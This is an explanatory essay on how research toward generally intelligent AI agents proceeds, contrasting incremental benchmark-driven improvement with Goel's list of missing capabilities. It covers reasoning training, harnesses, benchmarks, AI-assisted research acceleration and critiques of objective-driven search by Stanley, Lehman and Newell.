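# Paths to generally intelligent agents: improving current systems and working back from the goal

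## What do the bottom-up and top-down views claim?

A generally intelligent agent is a computer system that would be useful in many fields, learn new skills from little experience, and plan and carry out long chains of actions. Several AI companies are trying to build something like it, and researchers disagree about how much work remains. Most work on such agents is bottom-up, meaning that a team finds something an existing system does badly, fixes it, and repeats the process. Top-down work starts with a description of the finished agent and identifies what current systems still lack, usually as a list of missing capabilities.

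Shashwat Goel, a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany (*Curriculum Vitae*), framed the contrast this way in a June 2025 LessWrong post, *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI* (shash42, 2025). The post observes that research papers and product releases incrementally improve what exists now, in the hope of eventually reaching the goal. Goel thinks concrete progress happens this way, but argues that without also looking back from the goal, researchers cannot easily tell how much they have achieved or what still blocks the way. Goel wanted a list of those obstacles to help researchers choose problems and forecast progress, which Goel sees as breaking through walls rather than following a smooth curve.

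So the two views are not rival theories of how AI works, and a person can hold both, as Goel does. They compete over emphasis. A researcher with a year to spend can spend it raising a score that everyone already watches, or on an ability for which nobody has a good test yet. (Older writing on AI uses the same pair of words for a different distinction, in which "top-down" means symbolic AI, where programmers write the rules of reasoning, and "bottom-up" means neural networks, which learn from examples.)

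### How a current agent works

A current agent is built around a language model, which is a large neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a network as layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength called its weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In this way, the network learns patterns from data without hand-written rules.

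In pretraining, the first stage, the network works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, September 2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks this seemingly narrow task is special because good predictions require grammar and considerable knowledge of the world.

Reinforcement learning follows. In the version that taught models to reason through mathematics and code, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that this is convenient because only the outcome needs checking, so nobody has to write out correct chains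 of reasoning for the model to copy.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so they hold no information about events after the last date in the training text. A deployed model can use new information only if it appears in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. The model also keeps no record of its own between calls. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), developers who build on Claude models need software that packages the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions for the model again at every turn.

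That software, called the harness, runs a loop in which the model writes a command, such as a search or a file edit, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "agent" to mean a loop of this kind, with a model, tools, memory and feedback from the environment. When the record outgrows the context window, the harness can have the model summarise it and continue from the summary (developers call this compaction), or let the model keep notes in files.

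Harnesses also contain patches for the weaknesses of particular models, and these patches go out of date. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended long jobs too early as its context window filled, so it added a step that cleared the window. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer ended jobs early, which made the step unnecessary.

To compare agents, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, built one out of old news. The agents start on 24 December 2025 and move forward a day at a time. They can search only articles that had come out by the simulated date, and they forecast the answers to 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026. For each question an agent may name up to five outcomes and give each a probability. If $p_o$ is the probability for outcome $o$ and $y$ is what actually happened, the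 score is

$$1 - \sum_{o} \left(p_o - \mathbf{1}[o = y]\right)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the named outcomes and the true one, and the bracketed term is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for any other. Full confidence in the right answer earns 1, no forecast earns 0, and full confidence in a wrong answer earns −1. An agent that gives 60% to the true outcome and 30% to a false one scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.75. The best agent of spring 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, put the true outcome first on 25% of the questions.

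Two of the other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1, improved over the simulated months only when Goel and colleagues used their own harness, which included forecasting guidelines and a required memory update. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work.

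### The goal and its name

Goel chose the term "generally intelligent agent" because it covers the three qualities people want from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Generality means being useful for as many tasks and fields as possible. Intelligence means learning new skills from as few experiences as possible. Agency means planning and performing a long chain of actions.

Goel's definition of intelligence is the unusual one. In ordinary speech, a system that can answer questions on medicine, law and programming is intelligent. Goel calls that breadth generality, and judges the system's intelligence by how many examples it would need to learn a job that its training didn't cover. Real systems can also have one of these qualities and lack another. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely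 articulate.

Agency can itself be broken into parts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which has Goel among its lead authors, separates planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). Its example is an agent that books flights. The agent might plan to check the timings, baggage allowance and airline reviews for every flight, apply any discounts, and then choose on cost and travel time. To execute that plan, it must look up each detail and combine every result correctly with what it has found so far. An agent with a good plan can still fail in execution, for example by losing track of which flights it has checked.

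Goel used the term AGI in the post's title but avoided it afterwards, because some definitions may already be satisfied and others are too vague to work back from. Disagreement the following year over whether AGI had arrived supported this concern. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or be close, with its model Astra, while Agüera y Arcas told Musser that it arrived when models began to have language. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compared somewhat earlier models with four prominent definitions, including OpenAI's (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work), and concluded that they did not qualify.

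Goel likes the term "artificial superintelligence" even less. It usually means "better than humans", but humans differ widely from one another, and computers already beat all of them at some things, such as storing knowledge or fitting a curve to data. Goel also sees no reason to think that human abilities are the best possible. Some things that are easy for people, such as controlling a body, are hard for machines, and the reverse is true of breadth of knowledge. Goel would therefore measure progress separately for each of a range of capabilities.

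Todd argues that the human level is a natural place to draw a line, though any line is somewhat arbitrary because generality and skill are both matters of degree. A system with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that can do almost everything a person can do could act independently, more like an addition to the workforce, with much larger economic effects. Goel's definitions have no such line. "As many tasks as possible" and "as few experiences as possible" describe a direction for improvement, so an agent could keep improving indefinitely without anyone being able to say that it had reached the goal. Any endpoint would have to come from the items on the list.

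### What Goel put on the list

Goel's contents list opens with a heading for 2024, "Generality of Knowledge", which suggests that Goel regarded broad knowledge as largely achieved by then. The rest falls into two parts. Part I, "The Frontier", covers capabilities that a general agent needs and in which Goel already saw progress in mid-2025: reasoning, information seeking, tool use, action horizons of up to a year, and multi-agent systems. Goel's later research papers help explain what some of these involve, though they are not a commentary on the post.

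Under reasoning, Goel contrasts "algorithmic" with "Bayesian". "Algorithmic" probably means working through a problem that has a definite solution, and "Bayesian" adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in. Chandak and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They write that reinforcement learning has been highly successful on well-specified coding and exam-style questions, whereas forecasting needs reasoning about uncertainty. One of their sample questions is who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Deduction can't settle that in advance, so a good forecaster spreads probability over several candidates and shifts it as news arrives.

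Information seeking means finding out what one needs to know before attempting an answer. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trace the weakness of current models here to their pretraining text. The web holds a vast number of questions, but it rarely records the gap in knowledge that led someone to ask, and a question that helps one person may tell another nothing new. They trained small models on the game 20 Questions, in which the player has to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward only a correct final guess. Auzina and colleagues also rewarded each useful question on the way. After every answer they measured $b_t$, the probability that the model itself gave to the secret word, and paid out in proportion to the change

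$$\Delta\text{Belief}_t = \log b_t - \log b_{t-1}$$

whenever it was positive. A model with 4 billion weights won 13% of games before this training, 24% after training with a standard method that rewarded whole games, and 34% with the extra reward. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 670 billion weights, won 14%. The result supports the idea that information seeking is a separate skill which size alone does not bring. It does depend on having the right answer available during training, which is easy to arrange in a word game and harder in a scientific problem that nobody has solved.

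Tool use is the ability to act through software. An agent can do a lot with a few general tools. In late 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, using only a command line and a text editor. That was the best result at the time.

The heading on year-long action horizons has two branches. The first, which Goel labels "The Need for Memory", concerns input. An agent that worked for a year would take in far more text than a context window holds. In the benchmark by Goel and colleagues, GPT-5.5 went through 12.4 million tokens and several rounds of compaction to cover just three simulated months of news. The agent must also judge what to keep. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, Anthropic gave three Claude models the same means of summarising their past. With more room for this, Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84%, while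 Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43%. The second branch, long-horizon output, concerns producing a long series of actions and involves the distinction between planning and execution.

The last item in Part I is multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a job. For instance, one agent can give a subtask to another that starts with an empty context window, which keeps the details out of the first agent's context. Anthropic measured a 2.8% gain on BrowseComp from letting Opus 4.6 do this, which is small compared with the gains from better summaries.

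### What Goel left out or put off

Goel considers safety and modalities other than text, such as vision and sound, extremely important but beyond the scope of the post. A system could have every ability on the list and still be unsafe to use. Leaving out vision is in some tension with the aim of generality, because much ordinary work depends on it. Todd lists visual manipulation and navigation among the tasks that models of early 2026 did worse than almost all humans, and notes that they often failed at simple web navigation.

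The larger gap is intelligence itself, because Goel reserved the remaining capabilities that would turn a general agent into a generally intelligent one for Part II, "The Future", and expected these might take longer. The contents list marks Part II "TBA", and no sequel seems to have come out since. dblp's *Shashwat Goel*, a bibliography page that runs to October 2026, lists research papers on long tasks, forecasting, information seeking and adaptation. The news benchmark comes closest to Part II's subject because it tests whether agents adjust to events over months, though this connection is an inference from the subject matter.

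These papers are mostly bottom-up work on top-down questions. In the 20 Questions study, Auzina and colleagues found a weakness in existing models that Goel had listed eight months before, and removed it through training. A single article can also combine the two views. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* starts from a definition of AGI and identifies areas where GPT-4 and GPT-5 lose many points against it, such as visual processing and long-term memory. It then estimates what sort of advance would close each gap: ordinary incremental research, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a shift as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The gaps come from the definition of the goal, but estimating how to close them requires knowing what researchers can already do with current systems.

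## How does research that starts from current systems make progress?

Bottom-up research works in a loop. A team scores a model on a benchmark, reads the tasks it failed, guesses why it failed them, changes something, and scores the new version on the same tasks. If the score rises more than chance would explain, the team keeps the change and starts the next round from the improved system. Anthropic completed one round of this loop when it cleared Claude Sonnet 4.5's context window to stop the model from ending jobs early.

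That fix changed the harness. A team can also enlarge the network, change the training text, add a tool, or build new training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the result. In a comment on Zvi's blog post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis quotes a description of near-exact copies of websites such as Airbnb's, built for agents to practise on. Ruthenis likens this to the old expert systems, which specialists filled with rules by hand.

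Ideally a team changes one thing at a time so it can tell which change helped. But a full training run costs too much to repeat for every idea, so teams try ideas on small models first, which can mislead them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10<sup>25</sup>. In a small test, that design would look hardly worth keeping.

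Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 led with 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a system that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. New failures often become visible only after the old ones have gone. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares this to the yearly film show at a computer graphics conference, where each year's most realistic character looked like a cartoon by the next.

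The loop suits a field with no agreed theory of intelligence, because researchers who disagree about what reasoning is can still agree that one model solved more problems than another. Each round also helps the next, because companies can sell the better model to help fund further work and the model can write training material for its successors.

### From worked examples to long-running agents

Reasoning models show how far the loop can go. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked solutions into the prompt to make the model write out its own steps before answering. On a set of school math word problems, the largest model they tried, PaLM, went from 18% to 57% correct without any change to its weights. Small models gained little or got worse, and the steps they wrote were fluent but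 illogical.

Writing out steps plausibly helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens give it more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. The prompt worked whether or not this explanation is right.

According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 was good enough at using written-out reasoning that the company decided to develop the ability further, which led to its reasoning models. It trained these models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, an approach usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

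OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so checking them is trivial. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

OpenAI kept the recipe to itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one, in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its experimental model R1-Zero started from an ordinary pretrained model and saw no worked examples of reasoning at all. It earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. For each question the model produced a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and DeepSeek computed how much better or worse each one did than the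 rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. Suppose that 4 attempts out of 16 are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. This is a large part of why the method needed a strong pretrained model, since a weak one almost never answers correctly.

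R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The score reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled many answers per problem and took the most common one. The model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It also mixed languages and was hard to read. In the next iteration, DeepSeek showed the model a small set of readable solutions before reinforcement learning and, after some further stages, produced R1.

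DeepSeek also reports trying to score every step of the reasoning, and trying to search through a tree of possible steps as chess programs search through moves. Both methods built in more human assumptions about how to reason, and neither worked well enough to keep. R1's output was valuable training material. A smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 47% on AIME after its own reinforcement learning, but 72.6% after learning to imitate R1's solutions instead.

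R1 was hardly better than its predecessor at software engineering. DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because the tests take a long time to run. The next step was to extend the training to such tasks. Each attempt was now a whole run of an agent's commands and their results, with the reward given at the end, for instance if the repaired program passed its tests. OpenAI trained o3, released in April 2025, to decide for itself when to search the web or run code. AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with both the better reasoning of o1, o3 and GPT-5 and their ability to pursue objectives.

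Today's agents write out their thinking between commands, as PaLM did between lines of arithmetic, and they learned to do it well from rewards for results. Wei and colleagues worked from a hunch that showing the work would help, and DeepSeek from a supply of problems with known answers, so both could make progress without knowing what reasoning is.

### How large was the step?

Old and new models rarely take the same tests, so measuring progress over several years requires a common scale. Ho and colleagues (December 2025) built one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as the result of the model's ability $C_m$, the benchmark's difficulty $D_b$, and a slope $\alpha_b$ for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

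$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Fitting all the known scores together gives every model an ability score, even if some models have no test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this method. Anthropic has its own version, which, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines internal and external benchmarks.

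The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

A comparison by Anthropic's chief science officer separates the effect of the new training from that of better pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, looked at pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). The figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report:

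| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them and still scores below o1. Better pretraining is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gain, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the longer thinking time it made useful.

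### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the strongest general argument for this way of working in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which can use more and more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Within a single project, the available computing power hardly changes, so researchers naturally try to improve a system by building in what people know about the problem. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but once much more computation becomes available, a simpler method that can use it performs better.

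Sutton takes his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many chess researchers had wanted to capture how strong players understand the game, and were dismayed in 1997 when a machine relying on massive search beat the world champion. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He argues that because the human mind is too complicated for anyone to write its contents into a machine, researchers should build systems that can find things out for themselves.

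R1-Zero fits the pattern well, because plain rewards for right answers, applied at scale, worked better than step-by-step scoring and tree search. The pretrained model underneath fits less well, because its abilities come from an enormous amount of human writing. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models are partly a way of putting human knowledge into a machine, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

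Sutton's lesson counts against hand-built mechanisms, but not against lists of missing capabilities. A capability such as "the agent should still know next month what it learned today" is a goal, and a team can test for it while leaving the method open. Sutton's history gives good reason to be wary of prescribing a design, such as a memory module modelled on the hippocampus. In all four of his cases, somebody had already settled the goal, such as winning a game or transcribing speech correctly, and the argument was over how to reach it. Reinforcement learning needs a goal too, because someone must decide what earns the reward.

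The essay does raise a difficulty for anyone drawing up a list, because the entries are human ways of dividing up intelligence and a general method may acquire several of them together. R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers and learned, as a by-product, to check its work and change its approach. A team that had set out to build self-checking as a separate skill might have wasted its time. But Sutton's argument concerns the long run. It doesn't establish when a general method will reach any particular item, or that today's general methods are the right ones.

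### What drives the gains in 2026

Recent evidence suggests that progress depends more on better methods, and less on buying more chips, than a crude reading of Sutton would imply. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, adding that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation the company used. Ho and colleagues estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes roughly a sixth of the training computation it took a year earlier.

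The effects of better algorithms and more computation are hard to separate, though. If Davidson is right that many improvements help only in large runs, then a gain that looks purely algorithmic may depend on having a large computer. Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that find better algorithms.

AI now also assists the researchers who run those experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded, in a report that Zvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The estimate based on Anthropic's index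 was 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. It thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI contributing to research, mainly by assisting staff rather than working alone.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

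A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Perhaps the company was just late to start large-scale reasoning training. Each company's rate of improvement rose once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning training, and Anthropic's in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration.

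Anthropic's own account gives this some support. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of its predecessors, came from human research, and that the staff involved reported no significant help from AI. METR also accepts that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Its claim about AI concerns October 2026, so reasoning training could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could now be responsible for much of its continuation. The evidence for the doubling is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

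OpenAI attributes its rapid pretraining gains in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computation and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

### Can an AI run the loop?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model chooses the next experiment and draws the right conclusion from the last one, which is the part of the loop that calls for judgement. Its eight machine-learning tasks include selecting pretraining data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test acts as the "Researcher" and may only describe experiments. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in all.

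Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and asked how much chip time a model needed to match it:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needed}}{\text{chip hours the model needed}}$$

Both figures refer to the same score, so if an expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human.

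The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of the time taken, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The models' speed at reaching a good solution is now improving much faster than the quality of their final results.

They also run the loop less carefully than the best people do. The people with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The humans usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable bundled several training runs together and so seldom gave up on an idea halfway.

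Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature for precedents to 540 of the final submissions. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and some altered a method, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs found none either. The human experts didn't invent any components either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. The test therefore can't show whether people are better at invention, and a budget of forty chip hours may be poorly suited to it.

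### Does automation favour problems with checkable answers?

Current models probably do worse at research when they can't see how their work is scored, though the direct evidence is thin. The tasks in *TasteVal* were designed to be easy to score, usually in under 10 minutes. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the scoring method and gave no feedback on progress, as often happens in real research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had also worked with the score visible, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people facing the same difficulty.

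Choosing what to work on is harder to check automatically. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals from 1 to 5 and report how confident they were. They then used the scores given with strong confidence to form 92 pairs in which one proposal was preferred to the other. They estimate that human researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

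*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in four fields published in 2026. The agents were better at finding a field's directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches its researchers went on to pursue, and overall they fell well short of the human standard. But an agent with a better idea than anyone in the field would also score badly on this test. Both benchmarks measure agreement with people because no other measure was available, and the lack of one also makes it hard to train a model to do better.

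The same bias may affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. METR measured its doubling on well-specified tasks. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found after 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to verify, since programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning. If AI mostly speeds up the rounds of the loop that end in a score, capabilities without a good test could fall further behind even as overall progress accelerates.

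Researchers can sometimes create a check where none existed. Chandak and colleagues trained models to forecast on questions that later news had settled, and Auzina and colleagues found a way to reward a useful question before the final answer. It is harder to devise a quick test of whether a research problem was worth choosing, because finding out may take years.

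## Why might researchers need a list of what is missing?

Researchers have to choose a problem long before anyone can tell whether it was worth choosing. Goel, who posts as shash42, offers the list of missing capabilities partly to help with that choice. Goel calls it a personal compass, a reminder of which unsolved capabilities matter most, and suspects that AI companies already keep similar private roadmaps. People outside those companies can use and challenge a public list.

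### A target for effort

The value of a target is easiest to see when a job needs several abilities at once and none can stand in for another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent finishes a job with probability

$$P = p_{\text{reasoning}} \times p_{\text{tools}} \times p_{\text{memory}}$$

and that the three values are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2. The agent then succeeds about 17% of the time. A team that raises reasoning to 0.99 will see a healthy gain on a reasoning benchmark, but the agent will still succeed only 18% of the time. A team that raises memory to 0.4 doubles the success rate to 34%. If no popular benchmark measures memory, researchers who follow the benchmarks will tend to do the first kind of work. Real abilities overlap more than the formula allows, and a strong one can sometimes cover for a weak one, so the weakest is often hard to find.

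Goel adds that researchers are better off knowing what they don't know. Once someone has named a gap, researchers can design a test for it, as Auzina and colleagues did for information seeking. But Goel also worked on that study, so it is little evidence that a list helps anyone other than its author.

A list also covers only the gaps that its writer has thought of. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, named five areas for research: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He treated pattern recognition, learning and planning as ways of controlling search. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, points out that pattern recognition and learning have since moved well beyond search. Brooks then gives his own best guess at everything researchers still don't know, and says that it might soon look wrong as well.

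More recent guesses have had the same problem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) writes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that general understanding, learning from a few examples in the prompt, and reasoning once looked sufficient for AGI. Models acquired a good deal of all three but still could not automate 95% of knowledge work, which is roughly what Patel means by AGI. He concludes that intelligence and labour involve more than he had realised, and he expects to conclude the same around 2030, after progress on continual learning, the bottleneck he now emphasises.

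Patel's experience casts more doubt on whether a list is complete than on whether its entries matter. Reasoning proved useful even though it wasn't the last thing missing. To choose a problem, a researcher only needs to know that the goal requires a particular capability. Judging how close the goal is requires knowing that nothing else is missing, which is much harder to establish.

### When a distant goal misleads

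The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman object to using the goal as a target. They argue that the steps leading to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it, so a search that keeps only what resembles the goal will throw those steps away. They give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. You have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out.

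*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested the idea with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat. The candidates were controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. The usual method scores each controller by how close the robot finishes to the exit. If a wall blocks the direct path, controllers that drive the robot into the dead end beside the exit score well, while those that take the only open route, which starts in the opposite direction, score badly and are eliminated.

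Lehman and Stanley replaced that score with novelty. A robot did well if it finished somewhere that other robots had not. For a robot with behaviour $x$, the novelty score is the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours seen so far, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

This formula does not include the exit, yet the search for novelty found controllers that reached it in significantly fewer trials than the search for the exit did. In an earlier version of the experiment, on harder mazes, the search for the exit almost always failed, while the search for novelty nearly always succeeded. The search for novelty also produced two-legged walkers that went further than those selected for distance.

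Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures, provided a second test. A visitor picks images from a set, the program makes variations of them, and other visitors can continue from the result. A small network draws each image by computing the brightness of every point from its coordinates. One of the best-known results, a skull, took 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The visitors who chose those earlier images liked them for their own sake and weren't looking for a skull.

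Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, set six Picbreeder images as targets for the same algorithm that had produced them, replacing the human visitors with an automatic measure of resemblance. The algorithm recreated the simpler images, though with much larger networks than the originals, and never recreated the more complex ones. Because it had produced all six before, we know it was capable of producing the images it failed to recreate.

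The comparison is a little unfair to searching for a target. Picbreeder's visitors would have been happy with any striking picture, and the skull became important only after it appeared. Producing a particular picture chosen in advance is harder by any method. The visitors also had human taste, while the automatic search measured only resemblance to the target. Even so, research planners have the same problem as the automatic search, because they must judge early work before they know where it leads. By Brooks's count, researchers gave up on neural networks three times before 2006. Next-word prediction also does not look much like an agent that does a job.

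In both experiments, the damage came from throwing things out. A list of missing capabilities could do similar damage if funders used it to reject work that matched no entry. It would do much less damage if they used it as one reason among several to start a project. Stanley and Lehman's objection also applies to much bottom-up research, since a benchmark is an objective too. Woolley and Stanley aimed their paper at colleagues who judge algorithms by benchmark targets.

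Lehman and Stanley think more ambitious goals are generally more misleading. That seems to favour splitting "a generally intelligent agent" into nearer capabilities, each with its own test. But they doubt anyone can identify the right intermediate steps for a very ambitious goal. Their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* recommends exploring what looks interesting, which they distinguish from wandering aimlessly. A field with thousands of researchers can both test nearer capabilities and explore.

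### Will the parts add up?

Allen Newell, who helped to found both AI and cognitive psychology, worried about research that makes steady progress on separate problems but never combines the results. Newell (1972) commented on a symposium of experimental psychologists in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. He praised the papers, then asked where psychology would be if everyone present kept producing papers like them until retirement. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel.

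The questions never seemed to be settled. For example, when people hear three items in the left ear and three in the right at the same time, they find it easier to report one ear and then the other than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers on whether this was due to the time it takes to switch attention between ears. While Newell was preparing his comments, a new article attributed it to items fading from memory before they were reported, and he was confident that this wouldn't settle the question either.

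Newell thought experimenters too often failed to find out how each person was doing a task, and averaged results over people who were doing it differently. If each person learns something all at once but at a different time, the group's average rises smoothly, which wrongly suggests that people learned gradually. Later papers also cited the studies only briefly, as support for one side of a question, so new results never had to fit the details of the old ones.

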